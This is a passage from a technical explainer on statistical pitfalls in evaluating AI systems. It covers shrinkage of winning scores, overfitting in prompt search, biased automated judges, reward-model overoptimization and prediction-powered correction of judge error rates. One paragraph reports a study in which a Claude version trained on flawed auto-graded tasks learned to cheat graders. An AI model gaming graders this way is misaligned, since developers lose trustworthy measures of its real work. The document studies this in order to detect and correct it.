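Here m is the average score, s is the standard deviation of the options' true values, and e is the standard error of a score. The fraction in brackets is the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences between the options.

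The evaluator can calculate e from the number of test runs and estimate s from the spread of the scores. Suppose ten versions average 80%, the best scores 85%, the variance of the scores is 8 and the standard error is 2. Test noise accounts for 2², or 4, of the variance, which leaves 4 for real differences. The fraction is then a half, so the best version's corrected score is 82.5%. If the variance were only 4, noise would account for all of it and the corrected score would be 80%.

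The formula assumes that the true values and the errors are roughly normal, that the errors don't depend on the true values, and that each score is right on average. It also assumes that the options come from one population, so the evaluator had no reason beforehand to expect more from one than from another. It shrinks the score of a real breakthrough among ordinary candidates too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) allows for such cases by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor.

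The estimate of s is often poor as well. With only ten versions, the 95% interval for the estimated variance of 8 is about 4 to 27, so the winner's corrected score could be anywhere from 80% to 84%. Previous tests of similar changes are a better source for s than the ten scores alone, if the new options are in fact similar.

If every option has the same standard error, shrinkage lowers the winner's score but leaves the order unchanged. It can change the order when some options were tested on more tasks than others. Suppose the group average is 80% and s is 3 points. Version A scores 88% on 100 tasks, and version B scores 86% on 1,600. Their standard errors are 3.2 and 0.9 points, so the corrected scores are 83.7% for A and 85.5% for B, which makes B the better choice.

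Live experiments need the correction too, because a company that runs several also keeps the winners. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe an automated system that rewrites the instructions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, the company tested up to three candidates on real users for about 48 hours and kept the best candidate if that candidate raised the share of users who returned the next day. The measured gains compound to a total improvement of 29.4%, which shrinkage reduces to 13.2%.

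Only two of the eight rounds gave a convincing result on their own, though the corrected total is clearly above zero. Next-day retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period. That agrees well with the corrected figure, but Zhu and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation because the app was changing in other ways. Shrinkage also can't show whether people who return to a mental-health chatbot are getting better. As evidence that they are, the company relies on an association between app use and improvement on a depression questionnaire.

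### Automated search on a small test

Software that writes its own candidates can try far more options than a team of people could. Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote four new versions of its current instruction and scored them on a fixed selection set. It kept the best new version if that version scored higher than the current one. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 items not used for selection.

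The final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the separate items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. After the first round, at most 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, and in some settings only 4% were, so the search had many chances to keep a harmful change that happened to score well.

The same thing happened with GEPA, an established tool for optimising prompts. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, when GEPA selected prompts on 16 items.

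| Task | Gain on the selection items | Gain on separate items |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Classifying bank customers' messages | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 |

An inflated score can still reflect a real gain, and the search did greatly improve the classification of questions. But when Hu and Tang started GEPA from its own best prompt, its score rose by a further 25 points on both classification tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The search had picked prompts that happened to suit 16 particular items, not prompts that fooled the grader, which compared answers by fixed rules.

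The most reliable remedy was to score the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the search had not used. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items. A stricter rule for accepting each change, which required the winner on half of the items to win again on the other half, did not lead to better final instructions than keeping the top scorer.

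### A cost that the model leaves out

Fresh test items don't help if the simplified model omits something that matters in real use. For example, a coding agent might make many small edits to a program, with the company running a full test after every n edits and repairing the errors it finds. A larger n lowers the company's testing costs but gives errors more time to do damage.

In this invented example, each test costs $50, and the company estimates the cost of late repairs from a simulation in which errors are independent of one another. The model gives the cost per edit as

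S(n) = 50/n + 0.0005n

The predicted cost per edit is lowest where the slope of the curve, −50/n² + 0.0005, is zero. This happens at n = √(50/0.0005), or 316, where the predicted cost is $0.32.

In reality, errors breed errors. An edit that builds on a faulty one is often faulty too, so repairs become expensive faster than the simulation predicts. The real cost is

C(n) = 50/n + 0.0005n + 0.00001n²

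The company compares its model with real work, but only for intervals of up to 50 edits.

| Edits between tests | Predicted cost | Real cost | Excess over prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5.005 | $5.006 | 0.02% |
| 50 | $1.025 | $1.050 | 2.4% |
| 100 | $0.55 | $0.65 | 18% |
| 128 | $0.45 | $0.62 | 36% |
| 316 | $0.32 | $1.32 | 316% |

The prediction is off by at most 2.5% up to 50 edits, but at 316 edits the missing term alone adds $1.00. The real cost is lowest where −50/n² + 0.0005 + 0.00002n = 0, at about 128 edits. Choosing 316 instead gives a regret of $0.70 per edit, so the company pays more than twice what it needed to. Staying at 50, the longest interval it had checked, would also have been cheaper than 316, at $1.05 per edit.

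The recommendation would nevertheless look precise. If the simulation fixes the coefficient 0.0005 to within 2%, the calculated optimum lies between 313 and 319, but that range accounts only for uncertainty about the coefficient, not for the missing term. The comparison with real work was good enough for choosing between 25 and 50 edits, but it provided almost no evidence about 316, because the fixed cost of testing makes up $1.00 of the $1.05 at 50 edits and makes the other costs hard to detect. Measurements of real use at longer intervals can correct the formula (see the next section).

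*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A setting t can take any value from 0 to 1. The real outcome rises steadily to 1 at t = 0.99, then drops to zero at t = 1. A straight line fitted to unlimited data from randomly chosen settings has a mean squared error of only 0.0033. But the line is highest at t = 1, where it predicts an outcome of 0.995 and the real outcome is zero. Choosing the setting with one half of the data and checking it with the other doesn't reveal the problem, because both halves give the same line.

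Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that few real systems have such a sudden drop. But they argue that when a decision depends on many variables, more combinations have sparse data and predictions that are too high, and an optimiser tends to choose those combinations. To test this, they simulated assigning refugees to cities, with no policy able to raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A published evaluation method still reported gains of about 60%.

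Claimed gains for real refugee-matching systems range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can produce estimates that large when there is no gain, though it doesn't prove those claims false. Bastani and colleagues favour a check that doesn't use predicted outcomes. If past assignments were random, the evaluator can judge the new policy by the actual employment of refugees who happened to be sent to the city it would have chosen for them. This check becomes imprecise when there are many possible assignments, because few past assignments match the new policy's.

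### A judge that treats two versions differently

An automated judge can reverse a comparison between two versions even if it is accurate on both. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a small difference between the versions in the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) makes a real gain look like a loss.

The old version of an assistant gives good answers to 63% of tasks and the new one to 65%, a real gain of 2.0 points. On the old version, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so it passes 90% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. The old version's score is

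0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55%

If the judge is equally accurate on the new version, that version scores

0.90 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 60.25%

The measured gain is 1.7 points. Equal errors have multiplied the real gain by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.85, without changing its direction. Now suppose that the judge's sensitivity is only 0.87 on the new version, perhaps because it phrases good answers in a less familiar way. Its score becomes

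0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30%

and the gain of 2.0 points has turned into an apparent loss of 0.25. The judge now rejects a further 3% of the good answers, which make up 65% of the total, and this costs the new version 1.95 points. That is more than the 1.7 points it would otherwise have gained. A drop in sensitivity of 2.6 points would have been enough to hide the improvement.

More test cases make the wrong result more convincing. The table assumes that each version answers its own independent sample of tasks.

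| Tasks per version | 95% interval for the measured change, in points |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −4.6 to +4.1 |
| 10,000 | −1.6 to +1.1 |
| 100,000 | −0.7 to +0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.4 to −0.1 |

The interval narrows around −0.25 because that is the average change in the judge's verdicts. Only the smallest test's interval includes the real gain of 2.0. With a million tasks, the company would confidently reject the better version.

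Evaluators usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but that would probably miss this. In the example, the judge agrees with an accurate human reader on 92% of the old version's answers and 90% of the new one's, which most evaluators would find reassuring. They need to compare the judge's sensitivity and its specificity between the two versions, which takes many human labels. To estimate the difference in sensitivity to within 3 percentage points, people would have to find and label about 870 good answers from each version.

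A rougher check may be enough when the measured gain is large. Schultzberg shows that when the judge's accuracy differs between the two versions, this can shift the measured gain by no more than the difference in sensitivity or the difference in specificity, whichever is larger. If human labels show that both differences are below 1 point, a measured gain of more than 1 point has the right sign, apart from sampling error. Evaluators should be especially careful when the judge comes from the same model family as one of the versions, since language models sometimes favour their own writing.

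### Why searching harder can make the choice worse

Systematic error also produces an optimizer's curse. Suppose the options are equally good, but the systematic errors in their scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best-scoring of ten options then looks 4.6 points too good, and the best of a thousand nearly 10, however many tasks the test contains. A second test with fresh items removes the overstatement due to luck but not this part, because the same flaw raises the same option's score again.

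Stronger search can also reduce real quality, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. Developers use these scores to train language models or to pick the best of several answers. Asking people to judge every result would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model's scores in place of human judgement and called them gold scores. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, selected answers that a small model scored highly, and checked the gold scores of those answers.

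As they selected more strongly, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When the method was to generate n answers and keep the best-scoring one, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The quantity d measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the system would normally write, with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain is largest at d = α/2β. For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers and gives a gain of 1. Choosing the best of 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75.

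Normally distributed noise that is independent of quality can't explain this fall. With such noise, the shrinkage formula would hold, and a higher score would always mean higher expected quality, though less than the score suggested. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or there is another kind of error, such as a flaw in the reward model that becomes more common among the answers it scores highest. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

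The coding agent's test interval shows the same rise and fall. If the company limits its search to intervals of at most 50 edits, 50 has the lowest predicted cost, and its real cost is $1.05. With a limit of 128, the real cost falls to $0.62, but with no limit it rises to $1.32. The predicted cost falls each time the company loosens the limit.

More recent work asks how much search a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the real gain in a simplified setting where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

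gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the amount of search allowed, on the same scale as d², M is the number of comparisons between answers used to build the reward model, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, searching harder can still raise the limit. Once it isn't, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and further search may make the answers worse.

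Extra data raise the limit slowly. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the limit by only 38%. For best-of-n selection, K is about ln n − 1, so the number of candidates worth generating grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted relationship with up to 300,000 comparisons and found that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This study and the 2022 study both used a reward model in place of people, so neither can show at what point real users would notice a decline.

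Agents can exploit an evaluator more directly because they can act on the test environment. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on flawed, automatically graded tasks, and it learned to cheat where it expected a grader. If a developer uses such a grader to train or select agents, a rising score may therefore mean better work or more cheating, and the developer can tell them apart only with a check that the agent was not trained on.

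### When a crude model is good enough

A crude model is adequate if its errors can't change the decision. An error that is the same for every option matters only when the options must meet a fixed limit, as the earlier example of three assistants showed. A judge that is equally accurate on every version is also good enough for ranking them, although it makes the differences between them look smaller.

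A company can set a parameter less precisely when the real cost curve is flat around the optimum. In the coding example, any interval between 100 and 160 edits costs at most about 5% more than the best one, so a model that put the optimum at 110 or 150 would still have been useful. A flat curve in the model is not enough. The model's curve is fairly flat around its optimum of 316 edits, and it predicts that testing every 200 edits would cost only 11% more. In real use, testing every 200 edits costs $0.75 and testing every 316 costs $1.32. When a wide range of settings score nearly the same in the model, it is therefore sensible to choose the one closest to settings that someone has measured in real use.

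Options that are far apart are also easier to rank. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculate how much better the winner looks than it is when three options have equally spaced true values. The table gives this amount for different gaps between neighbouring options, both in standard errors of a single score.

| Gap between options | Chance of choosing the best | Average overstatement |
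|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The correction matters because the 2006 paper gave an overstatement of only 0.22 for a gap of 1. A gap of one standard error still leads to the wrong choice more than a quarter of the time, while a gap of three almost never does.

These figures cover only sampling error, and the gap must also be large compared with any difference between the two options' discrepancies. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points and the discrepancies could differ by as much as 5. A gap of 15 points would be enough to choose between the options, but a gap of 3 would not, even with a larger test.

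## Correct the model with measurements from real use

Measurements from real use can reduce a simplified model's systematic error. An evaluator takes some of the cases the model has scored, finds the correct score for each, and uses the differences to correct the remaining scores. This is easiest for a single number, such as a failure rate. Correcting a choice among many settings is harder because the model's error may differ between settings.

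### Correcting a failure rate

Suppose a company will keep an assistant in service only if at most 4% of its conversations contain a serious error. An automated judge flags 3.0% of 10,000 real conversations (95% interval 2.7% to 3.3%), so the assistant seems well within the limit. People then read a random sample of 400 of these conversations without knowing which ones the judge flagged.

| | People find an error | People find none | Total |
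|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Judge doesn't flag it | 8 | 380 | 388 |
| Total | 18 | 382 | 400 |

The readers find 8 errors the judge missed and clear 2 conversations it flagged, so the judge's count is too low by 6, or 1.5% of these 400 conversations. Adding this to the judge's 3.0% gives a corrected rate of 4.5%, which is above the limit.

The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave it that name and extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For an average, it is the same as a much older technique from survey sampling. With N judged cases, of which people have labelled n, the formulas are

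corrected rate = average of judge over N cases + average of (human − judge) over n cases

variance = V(human − judge)/n + V(judge)/N

Each verdict counts as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and V stands for the variance from case to case. In the example, the human-minus-judge difference is +1 in 8 conversations, −1 in 2 and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 10/400 − 0.015², or 0.0248. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0291. That gives

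variance = 0.0248/400 + 0.0291/10,000 = 0.000065

The square root is 0.81 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 1.6. The corrected interval runs from about 2.9% to 6.1%, which includes the 4% limit. It is therefore uncertain whether the assistant breaks the limit, although the judge's results had seemed to settle this. If the company has to decide now and had no opinion beforehand, the odds are a little under 3 to 1 that the assistant breaks the limit.

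Human labels alone would also have given 4.5% (18 of 400), but with an interval of about 2.0 points either way. People would have to read about 660 conversations to narrow that to 1.6 points without the judge, so the judge has saved them about 260. Running the judge on more conversations would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 human labels. Even an unlimited number would leave an uncertainty of 1.5 points.

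The corrected rate is half a point above the limit, so settling the question would take an interval of half a point either way. That would require about 4,000 human labels and 100,000 judged conversations, or about 6,600 human labels without the judge. The calculation also assumes that the average difference is normally distributed, which is only a rough approximation with ten disagreements. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide other intervals that don't depend on this assumption.

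### How much work the judge saves

The more closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, the fewer human labels are needed. With unlimited judged cases and the best weighting, the correction reduces the number of labels by a share equal to the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, the correlation is 0.67, so the largest possible reduction is about 45%, and the simple formula achieves 40%.

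Angelopoulos and colleagues report savings of similar size in other sciences. They needed 35 checked parcels of land to show that the Amazon had lost any forest, but only 21 when they also used predictions from satellite images. For a question about how many galaxies have spiral arms, using predictions reduced the number of labelled images they needed from 449 to 189. In every application they tried, an interval computed from the predictions alone missed the true value.

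The savings can be small when the human sample is tiny. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) used 30 labelled queries to measure how many of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet reduced the standard error from 4.45 points to 3.50, about as much as labelling 18 more queries would have. Having the model judge 60,000 queries cost $946, but 3,000 would have worked almost as well, presumably for about $47.

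A poor judge can make the estimate worse than one from human labels alone, because the correction then adds more noise than it removes. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), when people label only a small share of the cases, the judge helps only if the variance of its verdicts is less than twice their covariance with the human labels. For rare failures, roughly, more than half of the judge's flags must be right, as 10 of 12 were in the example.

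A refinement called PPI++ guards against this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight between 0 and 1, set to minimise the variance. If the judge is useless, the weight is near zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.78, which narrows the interval only from ±1.58 to ±1.53 points.

With few labels, the weight is uncertain. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation is larger than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.05 with 400 labels, which is easy to meet, but 0.19 with 30.

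### When the correction is wrong

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but it does assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases it corrects. Companies often break this assumption by reading the flagged conversations first. In the example, readers who saw only flagged conversations would have confirmed 10 of every 12 and lowered the rate from 3.0% to 2.5%. This correction would have gone in the wrong direction, because all the missed errors are in the 97% of conversations that nobody read.

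A company can sample suspicious conversations at a higher rate, as long as every conversation has some chance of being selected and the company knows that chance and weights the results accordingly. This weighting doesn't work for a sample of user complaints, because nobody knows how likely each user was to complain.

A correction can also go out of date. Suppose that the true error rate doubles to 9% in the following month while the judge keeps missing the same share of errors. It would then flag about 5.5% of conversations, and adding last month's 1.5 points would give 7.0%, which is 2 points too low. An alternative called the Rogan–Gladen correction uses the judge's error rates instead:

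true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of errors that the judge flags (10 of 18), and specificity is the share of error-free conversations that it does not flag (380 of 382). The formula gives the correct 9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also proposes a correction that stays unbiased when the labelled cases differ from the ones under test, given a mild assumption about the judge.

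However, the sensitivity in the example is estimated from only 18 errors and could be anywhere from about 31% to 78%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Prediction-powered inference is probably better when the company can label a fresh random sample each month, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when it can't. A new version of the assistant may change the judge's sensitivity, in which case neither method's existing correction applies to that version.

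Another mistake is to use the same human labels to tune the judge and to correct it. If a company rewrites the judge's instructions until they fit 400 human labels, it will find few disagreements on those labels, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. In their example with house prices, it produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often. The company can avoid this by keeping separate labels for the correction, or by dividing the labels into parts and checking the judge on each part with instructions written from the others.

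Small changes to a judge's instructions can also distort the accuracy it measures. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the worked examples in the instructions. When most of the examples were accepted answers, the measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark, while an equally strong skew towards rejected answers left the judge close to the human consensus. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual items. A company that edits its judge's instructions therefore needs to measure the correction again.

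Finally, the method assumes the human labels are correct. If the readers miss a fifth of the errors, the real rate is closer to 5.6% than 4.5%, however many conversations they read. Comparing their labels with the judge's won't reveal mistakes that both make. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that human annotators can be swayed by apparent authority, and that language models may favour answers with citations even when the citations are invented. A more careful second review of a random sample of the labels would give some idea of how often the readers are wrong.

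### Testing a robot in simulation

Robot developers have a similar problem, because each trial on real hardware takes time and someone has to reset the objects. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up an object and puts it on a plate or in a box. Its method, SureSim, uses a physics simulator in place of the judge.

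The researchers repeated each real trial in the simulator, with a 3D model of the same object in the same position. They scored both trials from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object. They used the average difference between the two scores to correct the average score from many additional simulated trials. The table shows how many real trials this saved for two control programs, one of which they tested on two sets of starting positions.

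| Control program | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The first program had learned to move a tomato to a plate from 200 demonstrations, and the researchers tested how well it worked with other objects. With 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the 90% interval for its average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. A squared correlation of 0.52 would in theory allow a larger reduction. SureSim probably doesn't achieve this partly because it gives the simulator full weight instead of tuning it, and partly because it guarantees valid intervals even for small samples.

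The results for π0, a general-purpose robot model, show how much a correlation depends on the mix of cases. Both tests used the same simulator and robot, but the second left out the hardest starting position. The simulator reproduced the difference between that position and the easier ones, but it couldn't predict which objects the robot would fail to handle from the easy positions. A developer who wants to simulate cases of similar difficulty should therefore measure the correlation on those cases rather than on a mix of easy and hard ones.

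Badithela and colleagues also made the simulator more useful without more work on the hardware. A robot's success can depend on millimetres, so they simulated each real trial from 20 positions within a 2 cm square and averaged the scores. The same method should work for simulated conversations, where a single run may succeed or fail by chance.

The intervals are guaranteed only if the real and simulated trials come from the same population. The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, but the additional simulations used objects from online libraries of 3D models. The researchers removed objects with no counterpart in the real set, but they don't show that the simulator's error is the same for the remaining objects as for those in the real trials. The intervals may therefore be somewhat too narrow.

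### Correcting a choice among versions or settings

A company that wants to choose between two versions needs human labels for both, since the judge's error rates may differ between them. If each version has 400 labels and error counts like those in the first example, the difference between the corrected rates is uncertain by about 2.2 points either way. With that margin, the company can detect a large improvement but not a typical small one.

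Divekar reports a case from Amazon in which the corrected method used 100 human labels and 8,400 verdicts from an automated judge to rank an existing search system and two new versions. A live experiment confirmed the ranking, and the best version raised daily sales by 4.07%. Without the correction, the judge's scores could not separate the versions.

Divekar's explanation that the judge inflated all three scores by similar amounts is incomplete, because equal inflation would cancel out in a comparison. The judge may also have compressed the differences or treated the versions unequally. The case is encouraging but not strong evidence for the method, since a random guess would rank three versions correctly one time in six.

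When the options are settings of a parameter, the company can't measure all of them and has to estimate the discrepancy between the measured ones. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a widely used model for this in 2000, to combine computer simulations of differing accuracy. A year later they published a version for comparing a simulation with real data. With S for the proxy score and Y for the deployment outcome, the model is

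Y(x) = ρS(x) + δ(x)

The number ρ (rho) stretches or shrinks the differences between scores, and δ(x) (delta) is the remaining discrepancy, which may vary with x. If ρ is 1, δ(x) is the whole discrepancy, D(x).

The judge that passed 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones in the previous section is an easy case. Its score S was 0.85Y + 5, so Y = 1.18S − 5.9. Here ρ is 1.18, which restores the differences that the judge had shrunk, and δ is −5.9 for every version. Two exact paired measurements would be enough to find both numbers.

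The shape of δ(x) is usually unknown, so researchers estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown curve that assumes nearby settings have similar values. The estimate stays close to the measured points, and its uncertainty grows with distance from them. *Fixed-budget optimal designs for multi-fidelity computer experiments* (2024) reports that researchers have used the Kennedy–O'Hagan model to simulate oil pressure and to design metal structures, among other things.

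Leaving out the discrepancy term, δ(x), is risky. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) describes earlier work in which fitting an imperfect simulation to real data without this term gave biased and overconfident parameter estimates. Including δ(x) doesn't make the estimates reliable, because a change in a parameter and a change in δ(x) can often explain the same data. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that the method can give unreasonable parameter values but is more robust at predicting real outcomes. For a company that only wants to choose a setting, the predictions matter more than the parameter values.

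The original model also assumes that the simplified models form a sequence from least to most accurate. This may not suit AI evaluations, since a simulated user and an automated judge leave out different things and neither is clearly better. *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (2021) replaces the sequence with a network of simulators. It predicted much better than the original model in an example with five simulators that had no natural order.

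### Moving in limited steps

Even a corrected model can be badly wrong about settings far from those that anyone has measured. Trust-region model management, a technique from engineering, therefore limits how far the company moves before it checks the model again:

1. The model recommends the best setting within a certain distance of the current one. This range is the trust region.
2. The company tries the recommended setting in real use.
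3. It divides the actual improvement by the improvement that the model predicted.
4. If the ratio is close to 1, the company keeps the new setting and widens the region. If the ratio is positive but small, it keeps the setting and narrows the region. If the ratio is zero or negative, it goes back to the old setting and narrows the region.

The company using the coding agent from the previous section runs a full test after every 50 edits, at a real cost of $1.05 per edit. Its simulation, which ignores how one error leads to others, gives 316 edits as the best interval and predicts a saving of $0.71 per edit. When the company tries that interval, the real cost rises by $0.27. The company goes back to 50 edits and tries smaller increases. It first doubles the interval to 100 and, when that also fails, halves the increase.

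| Change in the interval | Predicted saving per edit | Real saving per edit | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 → 316 | $0.71 | −$0.27 | −0.4 | Reject |
| 50 → 100 | $0.48 | $0.40 | 0.8 | Accept |
| 100 → 200 | $0.20 | −$0.10 | −0.5 | Reject |
| 100 → 150 | $0.14 | $0.02 | 0.1 | Accept, then narrow |

The company ends up at 150 edits, where the real cost of $0.63 is about 2% above the lowest possible cost. It gets there without finding out what was wrong with the simulation. But the method needs fairly precise measurements, because ordinary variation in repair costs could easily hide a saving of 2 cents.

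#### Using the rejected step

The failed move to 316 is also useful as a paired measurement. The simulation was too low by $0.025 per edit at 50 and by $1.00 at 316. A straight line through these two discrepancies rises by $0.00366 for each extra edit. Adding it to the simulation's formula, 50/n + 0.0005n, gives

corrected cost = 50/n + 0.00416n − 0.158

This is lowest at n = √(50/0.00416), or about 110. The real cost there is $0.63, within 2% of the lowest possible, so one additional measurement and a crude correction remove almost all of the regret. The correction is the case of the Kennedy–O'Hagan model where ρ is 1 and δ(x) is a straight line.

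The corrected formula predicts a cost of $0.75 at 110 edits, which is 12 cents too high, because the real discrepancy follows a curve that lies below the line between the two measured points. A company with a fixed budget of $0.70 per edit would wrongly conclude that it couldn't afford the agent. The formula is still good enough for choosing the interval. In contrast, correcting the simulation only at 50 edits would have raised the whole curve by 2.5 cents and left the recommendation at 316.

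If the company now measures the cost at 110, it will have three discrepancies and can fit a curve instead of a line. A parabola would give the true optimum of 128, but only because the missing cost in this invented example happens to be a parabola.

### Choosing the next real measurement

Measurements from real use are expensive, so a company should choose them for their effect on the deployment decision. One way is to estimate how much each measurement would improve the expected outcome and divide that by its cost.

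Suppose a company knows from long use that its current assistant succeeds 70% of the time. Two candidates have corrected estimates of 69% and 60%, with the same standard error of 4 points. But the first candidate has a 40% chance of being better than the current assistant, while the second has less than a 1% chance.

If the company could learn the first candidate's true success rate, it would switch only if that candidate proved better. Knowing this rate is worth 1.1 percentage points on average. Knowing the second candidate's rate is worth less than 0.01 points, so measuring it would waste money even at a tenth of the price.

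Measuring a bad setting in real use means accepting the harm or expense of running it. In the coding example, trying an interval of 316 for 10,000 edits costs the company about $2,700 more than staying at 50, while trying an interval of 100 for as many edits saves it $4,000. Fitting a line through the discrepancies at 50 and 100 gives an interval of 158 edits, which costs about 4% more than the best interval, so the cheaper measurement at 100 would have led to nearly as good a decision.

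Noise distorts the correction more when measurements are taken close to the current setting. If each measured cost has a standard error of 2 cents, measurements at 50 and 100 edits could give a recommendation anywhere from about 127 to 237 edits, while measurements at 50 and 316 would give one between 107 and 112. The second range is much narrower, but it excludes the best interval of 128 because it accounts only for measurement noise and not for the wrong shape of the line. A third measurement between 50 and 316 would test the shape.

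### When cheap data make the search worse

Software can select the measurements automatically. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far and measures the setting that looks most promising or most informative. A multi-fidelity version can also select a cheaper source, such as a simulation, for the next measurement. This should save money, but it can lead to a worse final choice than ignoring the simulation.

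*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this on a standard mathematical test function with six inputs. Each measurement of the function used 1 unit of the search budget, and each measurement from a substitute source used 0.2. When the substitute was a biased version of the function, a multi-fidelity search, which used both sources, found good settings faster than a search that measured only the function itself. When the substitute was an unrelated function, the multi-fidelity search never found settings as good as the other search did.

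The researchers suspect that the search spent too much of its budget discovering that the two functions were unrelated. Even when each measurement of the useless source used 0.8 units of the budget, almost as much as a measurement of the real function, one algorithm spent 82% of its budget there on average. Results also got worse when the researchers set the model to treat an informative source as more accurate than it was.

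Their remedy, rMFBO, runs a second, more cautious search alongside the multi-fidelity one. In each round, the cautious search proposes a real measurement, and the multi-fidelity search makes its own proposal, which may use the cheap source. The algorithm accepts the multi-fidelity proposal only if it meets two conditions:

- The combined model can already predict the result of the cautious search's proposed measurement with little uncertainty.
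- The multi-fidelity proposal would provide enough information about the best achievable value for its cost.

Otherwise, the algorithm makes the real measurement. When it accepts the multi-fidelity proposal, the cautious search continues with the combined model's prediction in place of the real result.

The safeguard worked well in most of the experiments. When the source was unrelated, the results stayed close to those of a search that used only real measurements. In a more practical test, the researchers tuned a program that predicts the progression of diabetes, using a version with 10 decision trees as a faster stand-in for one with 100. The stand-in was very good, and with one search algorithm rMFBO benefited from it almost as much as the unprotected search did. With another algorithm, rMFBO fell behind the unprotected search in the second half of the budget because it was cautious about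 a source that turned out to be reliable.

Mikkola and colleagues also prove a "no harm" theorem, which limits how much worse rMFBO can do than a search that uses only real measurements. The limit holds with high probability if rMFBO gets one extra real measurement, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With two parameters, ten rounds and the researchers' illustrative tolerance of 0.1, the permitted loss is over 2,000 on a scale where real values run from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that the guarantee is useful only in the first rounds and that they had little theoretical basis for the threshold in the second condition. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is, but most used artificial functions and none involved a language model's behaviour.

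A simpler precaution is to measure a small random sample both in simulation and in real use before the company pays for a large simulation. Thirty paired cases are enough to recognise a strong relationship, but not to tell a weak one from none, because even a worthless simulation could easily show a correlation as high as 0.36 by chance. If the pilot is inconclusive, it is safer to spend the next part of the budget on real measurements, unless the company has launched enough similar changes to know how well the simulation predicts them.

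## Decide which changes can ship without a live experiment

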